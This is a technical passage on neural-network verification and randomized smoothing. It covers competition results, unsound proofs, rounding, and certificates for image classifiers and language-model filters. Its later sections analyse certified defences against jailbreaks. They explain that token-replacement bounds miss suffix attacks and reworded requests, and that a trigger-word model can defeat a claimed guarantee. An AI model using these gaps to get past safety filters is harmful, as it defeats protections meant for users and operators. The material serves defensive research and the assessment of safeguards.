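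The multiplier β adds a split's constraint to the bound. On the branch where $x_1+x_2 \le 0$, the term $-\beta(x_1+x_2)$ is nonnegative for any $\beta \ge 0$, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. Over the whole square, $x_1+x_2$ can reach 2, but on this branch, adding the term with $\beta = 1$ cancels $x_1+x_2$ and gives an upper bound of 0. Earlier methods solved a linear program for every branch. With β, the solver needs only matrix multiplications, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of branches at once.

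CORA and PyRAT work forwards with *zonotopes*, which describe a set as a centre plus error terms. Two units can share a term, so a zonotope captures the fact that both depend on $x_1$. It also gives a bound of 3 for the two-unit network. Every unit that might be active or inactive adds a new term, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that tools discard some terms to stay fast.

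The difference between linear bounds and intervals grows quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two GPUs in a way that required intervals for part of the calculation, the bounds hardly changed with two layers but moved by 750 or more with six. A different way of dividing the work left the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34–39%. Memory often limits these solvers. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, and the slopes take up even more during branching.

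### Where solvers stood in 2026

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 answers and no errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write Vibecheck over two months.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Undecided |
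|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall share of 94% is hard to interpret. Nearly a third of the questions concern the sentence filters, which have 30 inputs and one hidden layer, but the proposers of the image benchmarks removed many easy questions. For the vision transformers, they dropped every image that a simple bound could certify and nearly every one on which a strong attack succeeded, so 123 of 200 is not the share a solver would prove for ordinary images.

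A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the solver answered all 18 questions about it. Some of these questions allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed, while the transformer questions let every input value vary by one brightness step.

Transformers are also harder to verify because of their structure. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) points out that their attention layers multiply and divide pairs of varying quantities, while a ReLU unit depends on one varying total. Splitting a ReLU unit once into its two linear pieces makes it exact, but a product of two varying quantities has no finite set of linear pieces, so splitting can reduce the error but never remove it.

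### Training networks to be provable

Developers can make a network easier to verify with *certified training*, which adds the verifier's bounds to the training objective. The competition's hardest image classifiers were trained with a method that combines the loss on attacked images with the loss on the worst outputs that interval bounds allow. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed these classifiers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

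| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness steps | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness steps | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 brightness step | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

For the network in the top row, the solver proved that 66.04% of images keep the right label whatever happens within two brightness steps per value. It left 6.58% undecided, so the true robust accuracy on these images lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. Certified accuracy favours the normal network, but the wide one may well be more robust, and only a faster solver could settle it. (The certified accuracy is itself a sampled figure, since each proof covers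 the surroundings of one test image.)

These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the network certified at eight brightness steps labels 57% correctly on unaltered images.

### What people have proved about language models

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and the results for language models support this.

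*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to prove that the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. At the largest change it highlights, 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples, but an attack changed the prediction on two of the certified samples. Raising a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 removed these errors and lowered the certified share to 40%. If researchers choose the multiplier because attacks then stop succeeding, the certificate depends partly on a failed search for counterexamples. The certified region around each sample is also very small, and probably contains no other text.

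*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a small GPT-2 model breaks a rule when planning the manufacturing steps for a part. For one part description, the method follows the possible outputs token by token and adds up the probabilities the model assigns them. If the explored outputs have a total probability of 98%, and those that break a rule have a total probability of 3%, then the chance of a broken rule must be between 3% and 5%. The proof covers the model's random choices for that one description and does not extend to others.

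*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA to verify single blocks of GPT-2 and other open models, and the NeuralSAT team is developing a method called ZonoGPT for larger GPT models.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query a model may need as many queries as there are inputs, since any input it skips could be a violation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. The paper instead uses sampling to check whether a model's outputs resemble those of a much simpler machine.

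### When the prover is wrong

A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, and usually depends on tens of thousands of lines of code. The competition's organizers had no independent answer for most questions, so they treated a reported proof as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

A verifier can report proofs that are unsound. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every question in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in the vision-transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark contains almost no questions that could expose an error,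 and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. ACT also proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 networks (35 against 127).

Zhou and colleagues built a test for this problem by planting counterexamples. They chose a random point near an image and trained a network to mislabel it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the region around the image. These two aims conflict, so at each step they also trained on attacks from recent rounds to stop the network from forgetting them. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any verifier that claims a proof for one of these regions has a bug, and the test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

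The 2026 competition included a 60-question version of this test. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD and then tries linear bounds, found no counterexamples. An engineer who relied on that PGD search would have concluded that none of the 60 regions contained a violation.

A verifier that passes may still have bugs that these particular networks do not trigger.

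The competition's full list of incorrect results needs careful reading:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The error counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate is an early version by a single developer, David Shriver, who reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples as the program wrote them out. The organizers accepted none of them, so many of Agate's 955 errors may be correct verdicts with invalid counterexamples.

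### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that doesn't hold for the deployed network, because most proofs treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(1 + 10^8) - 10^8$ equals 0 but $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ equals 1, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. The verifier also rounds, so the upper bound it computes may be slightly below the true maximum.

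A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculation by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness. In their 2026 description, they claim this only for runs on CPUs, not GPUs.

Rounding also complicated the competition's judging, and earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly. For the two-unit network, the input (1.00001, 0) gives $y = 2.00002$, which would have been accepted as refuting the property $y \le 2$, even though the property is true. One tool could have proved the property while another was credited with refuting it, and both would have received points. Since 2026, inputs must lie exactly inside the region. If the output misses the violation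 threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the judges' own run of the network also rounds.

In practice, the best protection against rounding error is a margin between the proven bound and the limit. The solver bounded the two-unit network's output by 2, which is 0.5 below the limit of 2.5. Rounding error in so small a network would be far less than 0.5.

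### Entrants that sample

Most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, often from random points. This search does not affect soundness, because the proof does not depend on it. Some competition entrants, however, also use samples to support the claim that no counterexample exists.

NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a conformal prediction method for large networks. The NNV team says this method can provide "only probabilistic guarantees". The published results do not show which of the two tools' verdicts, if any, came from it.

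SobolBox samples points spread evenly through the region, then uses optimization to look for the highest and lowest outputs. If the range it finds contains no violation, it usually answers "unsat", the competition's term for a region without counterexamples. These answers show only that the search found no violation. The true range may be wider, so SobolBox's author, Sarthak Das, calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

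SobolBox nevertheless received credit for 204 such answers, and full marks on two benchmarks. On a third, which tests networks that generate road images, it received credit for nine, one more than any other tool, and two penalties. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Even if judges could catch every error, a tool that guesses "unsat" would gain points on average as long as it was right more than 15 times in 16. A user who needs a worst-case guarantee therefore needs to know how a tool produces its answers, as well as its score.

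### Proofs that a second program can check

Some verifiers write out a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. For the two-unit network, the proof would be a list of three cases:

- If $x_1+x_2 \le 0$, then $y \le (x_1-x_2)/2 + 1 \le 2$.
- If $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1-x_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1+x_2 \le 2$.
- If $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1-x_2 \ge 0$, then $y = 2x_1 \le 2$.

The checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the arithmetic in each line is right. It can use exact fractions, which eliminates the verifier's rounding errors but not the deployed network's. It does not matter how the verifier found the cases or whether its code contains bugs, because only an error in the checker could let a false proof through. The checker may be short enough for people to verify in full.

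Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-producing method works with a specific verifier and cannot test the others. Proofs can also be very long, because they need an entry for every branch the solver closed. If every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

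### The proof covers what someone wrote down

A correct proof covers only the region and property in the specification, and both can be far from what people care about. One competition benchmark concerns indoor robots that must recognize objects when their camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but these cover only tiny camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot that bumps into a table would exceed them.

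The sentence filters are closer to real use. Some detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer honestly. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. A proof covers every point in this box, including points that match no sentence, but not paraphrases that land outside it. The proof also assumes that the language model produces the right numbers.

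Sometimes the property itself depends on a learned component. In the road-image benchmark, a generated picture must show a vehicle at the requested distance. Nobody has a formula for checking that, so a second network estimates the distance, and the proof shows only that this estimate stays close to the requested distance.

A system can also fail even when its learned component satisfies its specification. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that most verification research studies networks in isolation, and they compare tools that analyse a network together with the machine it controls. One of their test cases is VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft's path depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the pilot responds, so proving that each advisory is reasonable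 for the current positions is not enough. The tools therefore follow all possible paths and check whether the two aircraft can come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This analysis assumes that the other aircraft flies level, so the proof does not cover an encounter in which it starts to climb.

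## Randomized smoothing: a worst-case guarantee obtained by sampling

Randomized smoothing produces a guarantee for every input in a ball, as a complete solver does, but it only runs the network on random inputs. This seems to contradict the earlier examples, in which networks almost never failed under random noise but still had errors very close by.

Smoothing leaves those errors in place, but the defender no longer relies on the network's answer to any single input. To label an image, the system makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the label with the most votes. The defender chooses the noise distribution, so it is known exactly. The adversary can choose the image but not the noise added afterwards. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly.

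### The theorem and its proof

Call the original network $f$ and the noise level $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $f$ gives noisy copies of $x$ the label $A$ with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then

$$g(x+\delta) = A \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

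The length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. The theorem holds for any $f$, regardless of its size.

The proof fixes one change $\delta$ and asks how badly it could hurt the vote.

1. Noisy copies of $x$ follow a Gaussian centred on $x$, and noisy copies of $x+\delta$ follow the same Gaussian centred on $x+\delta$. The network labels some set $S$ of points $A$. All that is known about $S$ is that it has probability at least $p$ under the first Gaussian.
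2. In the worst case, $S$ has as little probability as possible under the second Gaussian. For each point $z$, compare the two densities:

$$\frac{\text{density around } x+\delta}{\text{density around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x) - \lVert\delta\rVert^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

3. To collect probability $p$ under the first Gaussian at the lowest cost under the second, take the points with the smallest ratio first. Any other choice swaps some of these points for more expensive ones. This is the *Neyman-Pearson lemma* from the theory of hypothesis tests.
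4. The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $S$ is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For its probability to be $p$ under the first Gaussian, the boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
5. Moving the centre by $\lVert\delta\rVert$ toward this boundary lowers the probability of $S$ to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$. This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so $A$ still wins the vote.

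The radius is the same as the flat-boundary distance calculated earlier. That calculation relied on a guess about the shape of the errors, but no guess is needed here because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, since the network might have a flat boundary.

With more than two labels, the theorem can also use an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's share. The radius is then $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. The simpler formula combines all the other labels into one.

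### A worked certificate

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then count how often the network predicts that label on 100,000 new copies.

Suppose that all 100,000 agree. At 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure bound gives

$$p \;\ge\; 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$$

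and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.81. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is about 1.9. If only 99% of the copies agree, the Clopper-Pearson limit on $p$ gives a radius of about 1.1, and with 90% agreement it is 0.63.

A larger radius quickly becomes expensive, even when every copy agrees:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on $p$ (99.9% confidence) | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
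|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1 million | 0.999993 | 2.17 |
| 10 million | 0.9999993 | 2.41 |

Doubling the radius from 1.9 to 3.8 would take more than 500 trillion copies. Stronger noise can also double the radius for the same $p$, but it makes the copies harder to recognize. Extra copies increase the radius less when the vote is less one-sided. At 90% agreement, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the radius only from 0.63 to 0.56.

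### Which part is certain and which part is statistical

If $p$ is at least 0.99993, no change shorter than the radius can alter the smoothed label, whatever the attacker's method or computing power. Only the estimate of $p$ is uncertain. At 99.9% confidence, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at this level, so the expected number of false certificates was at most 0.5.

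Making the risk of a false certificate negligible reduces the certified radius only slightly. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, lowering the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.77. The lower risk is useful when an adversary can resubmit an image many times, since each run draws new noise and gives another chance of a false certificate.

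The noise also has to stay unpredictable. In the threat model of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the attacker knows the network's weights and the clean input, but not the noise the system will draw for the query. An attacker who knew the noise could search for a change to the input that fools the network on those particular noisy copies.

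In use, the system may receive an image that somebody has already altered. A certificate of radius 1.9 around that image implies that any original within that distance would have received the same label, but not that the label is right.

### The vote that actually runs

The theorem describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a deployed system counts a finite number, so its result can differ from the ideal one, especially near the edge of the ball. In the worked example, a change of length 1.8 could lower the winning label's share to 58%. The label would still win the ideal vote, but in a vote of 100 copies it would fail to win a majority more than 5% of the time.

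Cohen and colleagues deal with this by letting the system abstain when the vote is too close. At a 0.1% error probability, the leading label needs at least 67 votes out of 100 in a two-way vote. If that label's true share is 58%, the system would abstain about 95% of the time. An adversary inside the certified ball can therefore rarely cause a wrong answer, but may be able to stop the system from answering. Whether this is acceptable depends on the application, since a photo archive can leave an image unlabelled but a car must still do something.

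Abstentions are less common on ordinary images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the ImageNet system abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### What a radius of 1.9 is worth

A radius of 1.9 sounds large for inputs between 0 and 1, but it is a budget for the whole image. An attacker could spend it by changing 100 of the 150,528 inputs by 48 brightness steps each. Spread over all of them, it allows

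$$\frac{1.9}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0049 \approx \frac{1.25}{255}$$

or about one and a quarter brightness steps per input. Attacks on image classifiers often allow 8 steps per input. To cover those, the radius would have to be about 12.2, and with 100,000 unanimous copies this requires $\sigma = 3.2$, which is noise more than three times as large as the full range from black to white. Few images would still be recognizable.

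### Accuracy and cost

A network trained only on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones, so its votes certify little. Developers can train the network on noisy images or remove the noise before classification. The theorem still holds with a denoiser, because $f$ is then the denoiser and the network combined.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser. They found that it misestimates the noise and passes slightly wrong images to the classifier, so they trained the classifier on the worst of these errors. Their certified accuracies on ImageNet are among the highest reported. They compare their results with those of a 2022 method by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which also uses a diffusion model.

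| Radius | Brightness steps per input, if spread evenly | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini's method, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Accuracy of the 2025 system without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 59% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% | 68% |

Certified accuracy has improved since 2019, but the smaller differences may be due to sampling error. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images, so their 74% is consistent with a true certified accuracy between 64% and 82%. The last column shows that the noise used to certify the larger radii lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 79% to 68%.

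*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10, for a different measure of distance (the sum of the changes). At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy is 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method it lists. However, the method calculates the vote by passing the noise through a simplified, locally linear version of the network, and the theorem needs a lower limit on the real network's vote. Without a proven bound on the error of the simplification, these figures do not belong in the same table as the others.

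Computing time is the other main obstacle. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds, while a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. They report that it needs 85 times less computation to run than diffusion-based methods, with certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average.

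Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation further by weakening the guarantee. Their test scores a single noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the score passes a threshold set in advance on calibration data, much as in conformal prediction. At a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of ImageNet images, while ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70%. Choosing the label still took 50 copies, so the total number of copies fell by a factor of 39. The test guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are both approved and given a label that the adversary has changed. This guarantee holds for any change within the radius, but only on average over randomly drawn original inputs. An adversary who can also choose which inputs to attack could concentrate on the ones where the test fails.

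Some networks can be certified without sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. A single run then gives a certificate with no statistical error. However, restricting the design lowers certified accuracy. In a comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues at a radius of 0.14, an earlier network of this kind from 2023 reached 35% certified accuracy and smoothing reached 56%, though the two used different architectures.

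### Votes that leave copies out

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding noisy copies that look meaningless and counting only the rest can produce false certificates. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and one label wins 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all copies were kept and given that label. The theorem applies to the 9%, because the share of copies that the filter keeps can change when the adversary moves the input.

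Their smallest counterexample has a one-dimensional input and $\sigma = 1$. The network outputs 0 below −1 and 1 above 1, and the filter discards everything in between. At −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, even though the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

Keeping the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. Label 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and label 1 has 13.6%, and the two-label formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found actual label changes inside the radii that the uncorrected formula gave for a published filter. The uncorrected formula is still valid for some filters, including any that keeps a convex region of inputs.

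### Noise for text

Adding a small Gaussian number to a word makes no sense, so defenders of language models hide or delete words at random. The proof is simpler than the Gaussian one. Suppose that a prompt has $N$ tokens, each noisy copy shows a random $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $r$ tokens. A copy that shows none of the replaced tokens is the same for both prompts. The probability of this is

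$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

so the attack can lower any label's share by at most $1-\rho$. With two labels, say "refuse" and "comply", the winner is safe if $p - (1-\rho) > 1/2$.

If a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy shows 10 of them, this method can certify the winning label against up to six replaced tokens, provided that label has more than 97.8% of the votes. If each copy shows 30 tokens, it can certify the label against only one replacement. If each copy shows 50 or more, it cannot certify the label against even one, because a single replaced token then appears in at least half the copies.

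Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They trained Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from partial text, and they recommend showing 70% of the tokens. Their theorem requires a lead over the runner-up of more than $1-2\rho$, but their proof gives $2(1-\rho)$. With 70% of the tokens visible and one token replaced, $\rho$ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible. The guarantee would fail, for example, for a model that complies whenever it sees a certain trigger word, because it would comply on 70% of the copies.

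The recommended setting therefore certifies no replacements, although Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack. Even their published inequality could certify at most seven replacements with the 100,000 copies they used. The defence may still be useful, since it cut that attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result doesn't prove that other attacks would fail. Showing the model only 10% of the tokens would allow valid certificates, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 34.2% at that setting, compared with 67.9% at the recommended one.

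Hiding tokens leaves the length of the prompt unchanged, so the proof covers only replacements, but many jailbreaks add a suffix. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also covers insertions and deletions by removing tokens from the text completely. Two texts that differ by a few edits share a long sequence of tokens, and random deletion can reduce both to the same fragment. If each token is deleted with probability $\psi$, then $r$ replacements lower a label's share of the vote by at most $1-\psi^r$. At a deletion rate of 90%, a unanimous vote can withstand six replacements.

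AdaptDel deletes more from long texts, which can usually still be classified with fewer of their words. Its certified region contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than those of earlier methods. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional replacement multiplies the number of texts by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to only about five extra edits.

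Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to preserve meaning by filling the hidden positions with synonyms. First, a language model reduces the prompt to its most important words. The system then creates noisy versions, keeps the largest cluster of versions with similar meanings, and counts votes within it. The certificate covers a number of replaced words in the shortened prompt. There are several reasons to doubt it:

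- The attacker edits the original prompt, and one edit there could lead the language model to select different words. The certificate does not cover this step.
- The bound multiplies $1-\rho$ by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 enlarges the certified radius, but it cannot hold for every network, because a network that reacts to a trigger word can shift by the full $1-\rho$.
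- The count leaves out the discarded versions, which is the mistake that Khilji and colleagues describe. Their counterexample uses Gaussian noise, but votes on text can change in the same way when an edit affects which versions survive.

### Whether a paraphrase falls inside

An attacker could reword the request "Tell me how to pick a lock" as "What is the technique for opening a door without its key?", which takes ten word edits. In practice, none of these methods could certify that many edits for a seven-word prompt. A filter that had such a certificate would be useless, because every sentence of ten words or fewer is within ten edits of the original and the filter would have to refuse them all.

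Even a radius of one edit is too large here, because it includes "Tell me how to pick a card". Longer prompts leave more room for harmless edits, but a full paraphrase of a long prompt also changes more words. Sampling more noisy copies cannot fix this, because the problem is the measure of distance. These certificates can rule out attacks that swap or insert a few tokens. The certified region may also include a paraphrase that changes only one or two words, but it does not include a request reworded from scratch.

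### Images together with text

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged, and has a second model judge each answer as harmful or harmless. The model and judge together form a classifier with two labels, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly. For a robot that chooses among fixed commands, the commands can serve as the labels.

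The certified set contains every image within the radius, combined with that exact prompt. A paraphrased prompt is outside it, however small the change.

Seferis and colleagues also argue that the judge can be imperfect. If it errs at the same rate $\varepsilon < 1/2$ in both directions and gives a label at least a share $q > 1/2$ of the votes, the label's true share is at least $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is no lower than $q$. This argument depends on the two error rates being equal. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 30% of harmful ones. If 60% of the noisy copies lead to harmful answers, the judge flags only 42%, and "harmless" wins the vote with 58%. The certificate then correctly guarantees that the judge's wrong verdict will not change.

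Separate certificates for image and text do not cover an attacker who makes small changes to both. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "unsafe", and the permitted text change and the permitted image change can each flip the label on 30% of all copies. Either change alone leaves a 60% majority labelled "unsafe", but both together could leave only 30%. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the Neyman-Pearson argument to both kinds of noise at once. The paper tests the method on memes whose picture and caption are each harmless alone but hateful together.

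Their filter can also flag an input when fewer than half of its noisy copies are classified as unsafe. If the threshold is $\tau$, the radius for changes to the image alone is $\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, lowering $\tau$ from 50% to 10% doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28, but the filter then also flags harmless inputs if a tenth of their noisy copies are classified as unsafe. The joint certificate covers any combination of a limited number of token changes and an image change within the radius. A completely rewritten caption usually exceeds the token limit, so the certificate does not cover it even if the image is unchanged.

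## Claims between the average and the worst case

Many published results about learned components are worst-case in one respect, such as how someone alters a photograph, and average-case in another, such as which photograph is altered. These results fall between plain failure rates and full worst-case guarantees, but readers can easily mistake them for full guarantees.

### A worst case around each sampled input

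Certified accuracy is the most familiar mixture. If $B(x)$ is the perturbation ball around an input $x$, the claim has the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,B(x) \text{ contains a violation}\,] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

An adversary picks the change inside the ball but not the original input, which is drawn at random. In the results described earlier, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against changes of two brightness steps. Each certificate is a proof about one image, but the percentage is only an estimate of the share for all images from the same source, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. It does not apply to photographs from another source. An adversary who can also choose which photograph to alter will start with one that the solver could not certify.

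The zero-failure bound also applies here, so if a solver certifies the balls around 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of inputs have a violation in their ball. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) points out that a dataset cannot cover every input, so such checks only estimate robustness over the whole input space. Its method compares two copies of the network on different inputs to bound how much the output can change anywhere in that space.

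A useful classifier cannot keep the same label everywhere within a fixed distance of every input, because some inputs lie beside the boundary between two labels. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) therefore require robustness only where the network is confident, meaning that it gives its chosen label a high probability. For each sampled input, they record the confidence and the distance to the nearest change of label. A separate program, the *local robustness oracle*, measures the distance and can be either an attack or a verifier.

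Suppose a user wants inputs with confidence of at least $\kappa$ to be safe up to a distance $\rho$. On a plot of confidence against distance, the counterexamples fill the corner where confidence is at least $\kappa$ and distance is below $\rho$. The zero-failure bound would be enough for one corner fixed in advance. But users want to read off a safe distance for any confidence after seeing the results, so the sample has to hit every corner whose probability is at least $\varepsilon$. A sample that does this is called an *ε-net*, and a random sample of $s$ inputs is very likely to be one.

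1. Suppose that the sample misses some corner of probability $\varepsilon$ or more. A second sample of the same size would probably put at least $\varepsilon s/2$ points in that corner.
2. Pool the two samples and split the $2s$ points at random into halves. The chance that all of the corner's points land in the second half is at most $2^{-\varepsilon s/2}$.
3. There are infinitely many corners, but they can pick out at most $(2s)^2$ different subsets of the pooled points, because two numbers define a corner. By the union bound, the chance of missing any likely corner is at most about $(2s)^2\,2^{-\varepsilon s/2}$.

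The last factor shrinks much faster than $(2s)^2$ grows, so a large enough sample works. The argument doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because it reduces each image to a pair of numbers.

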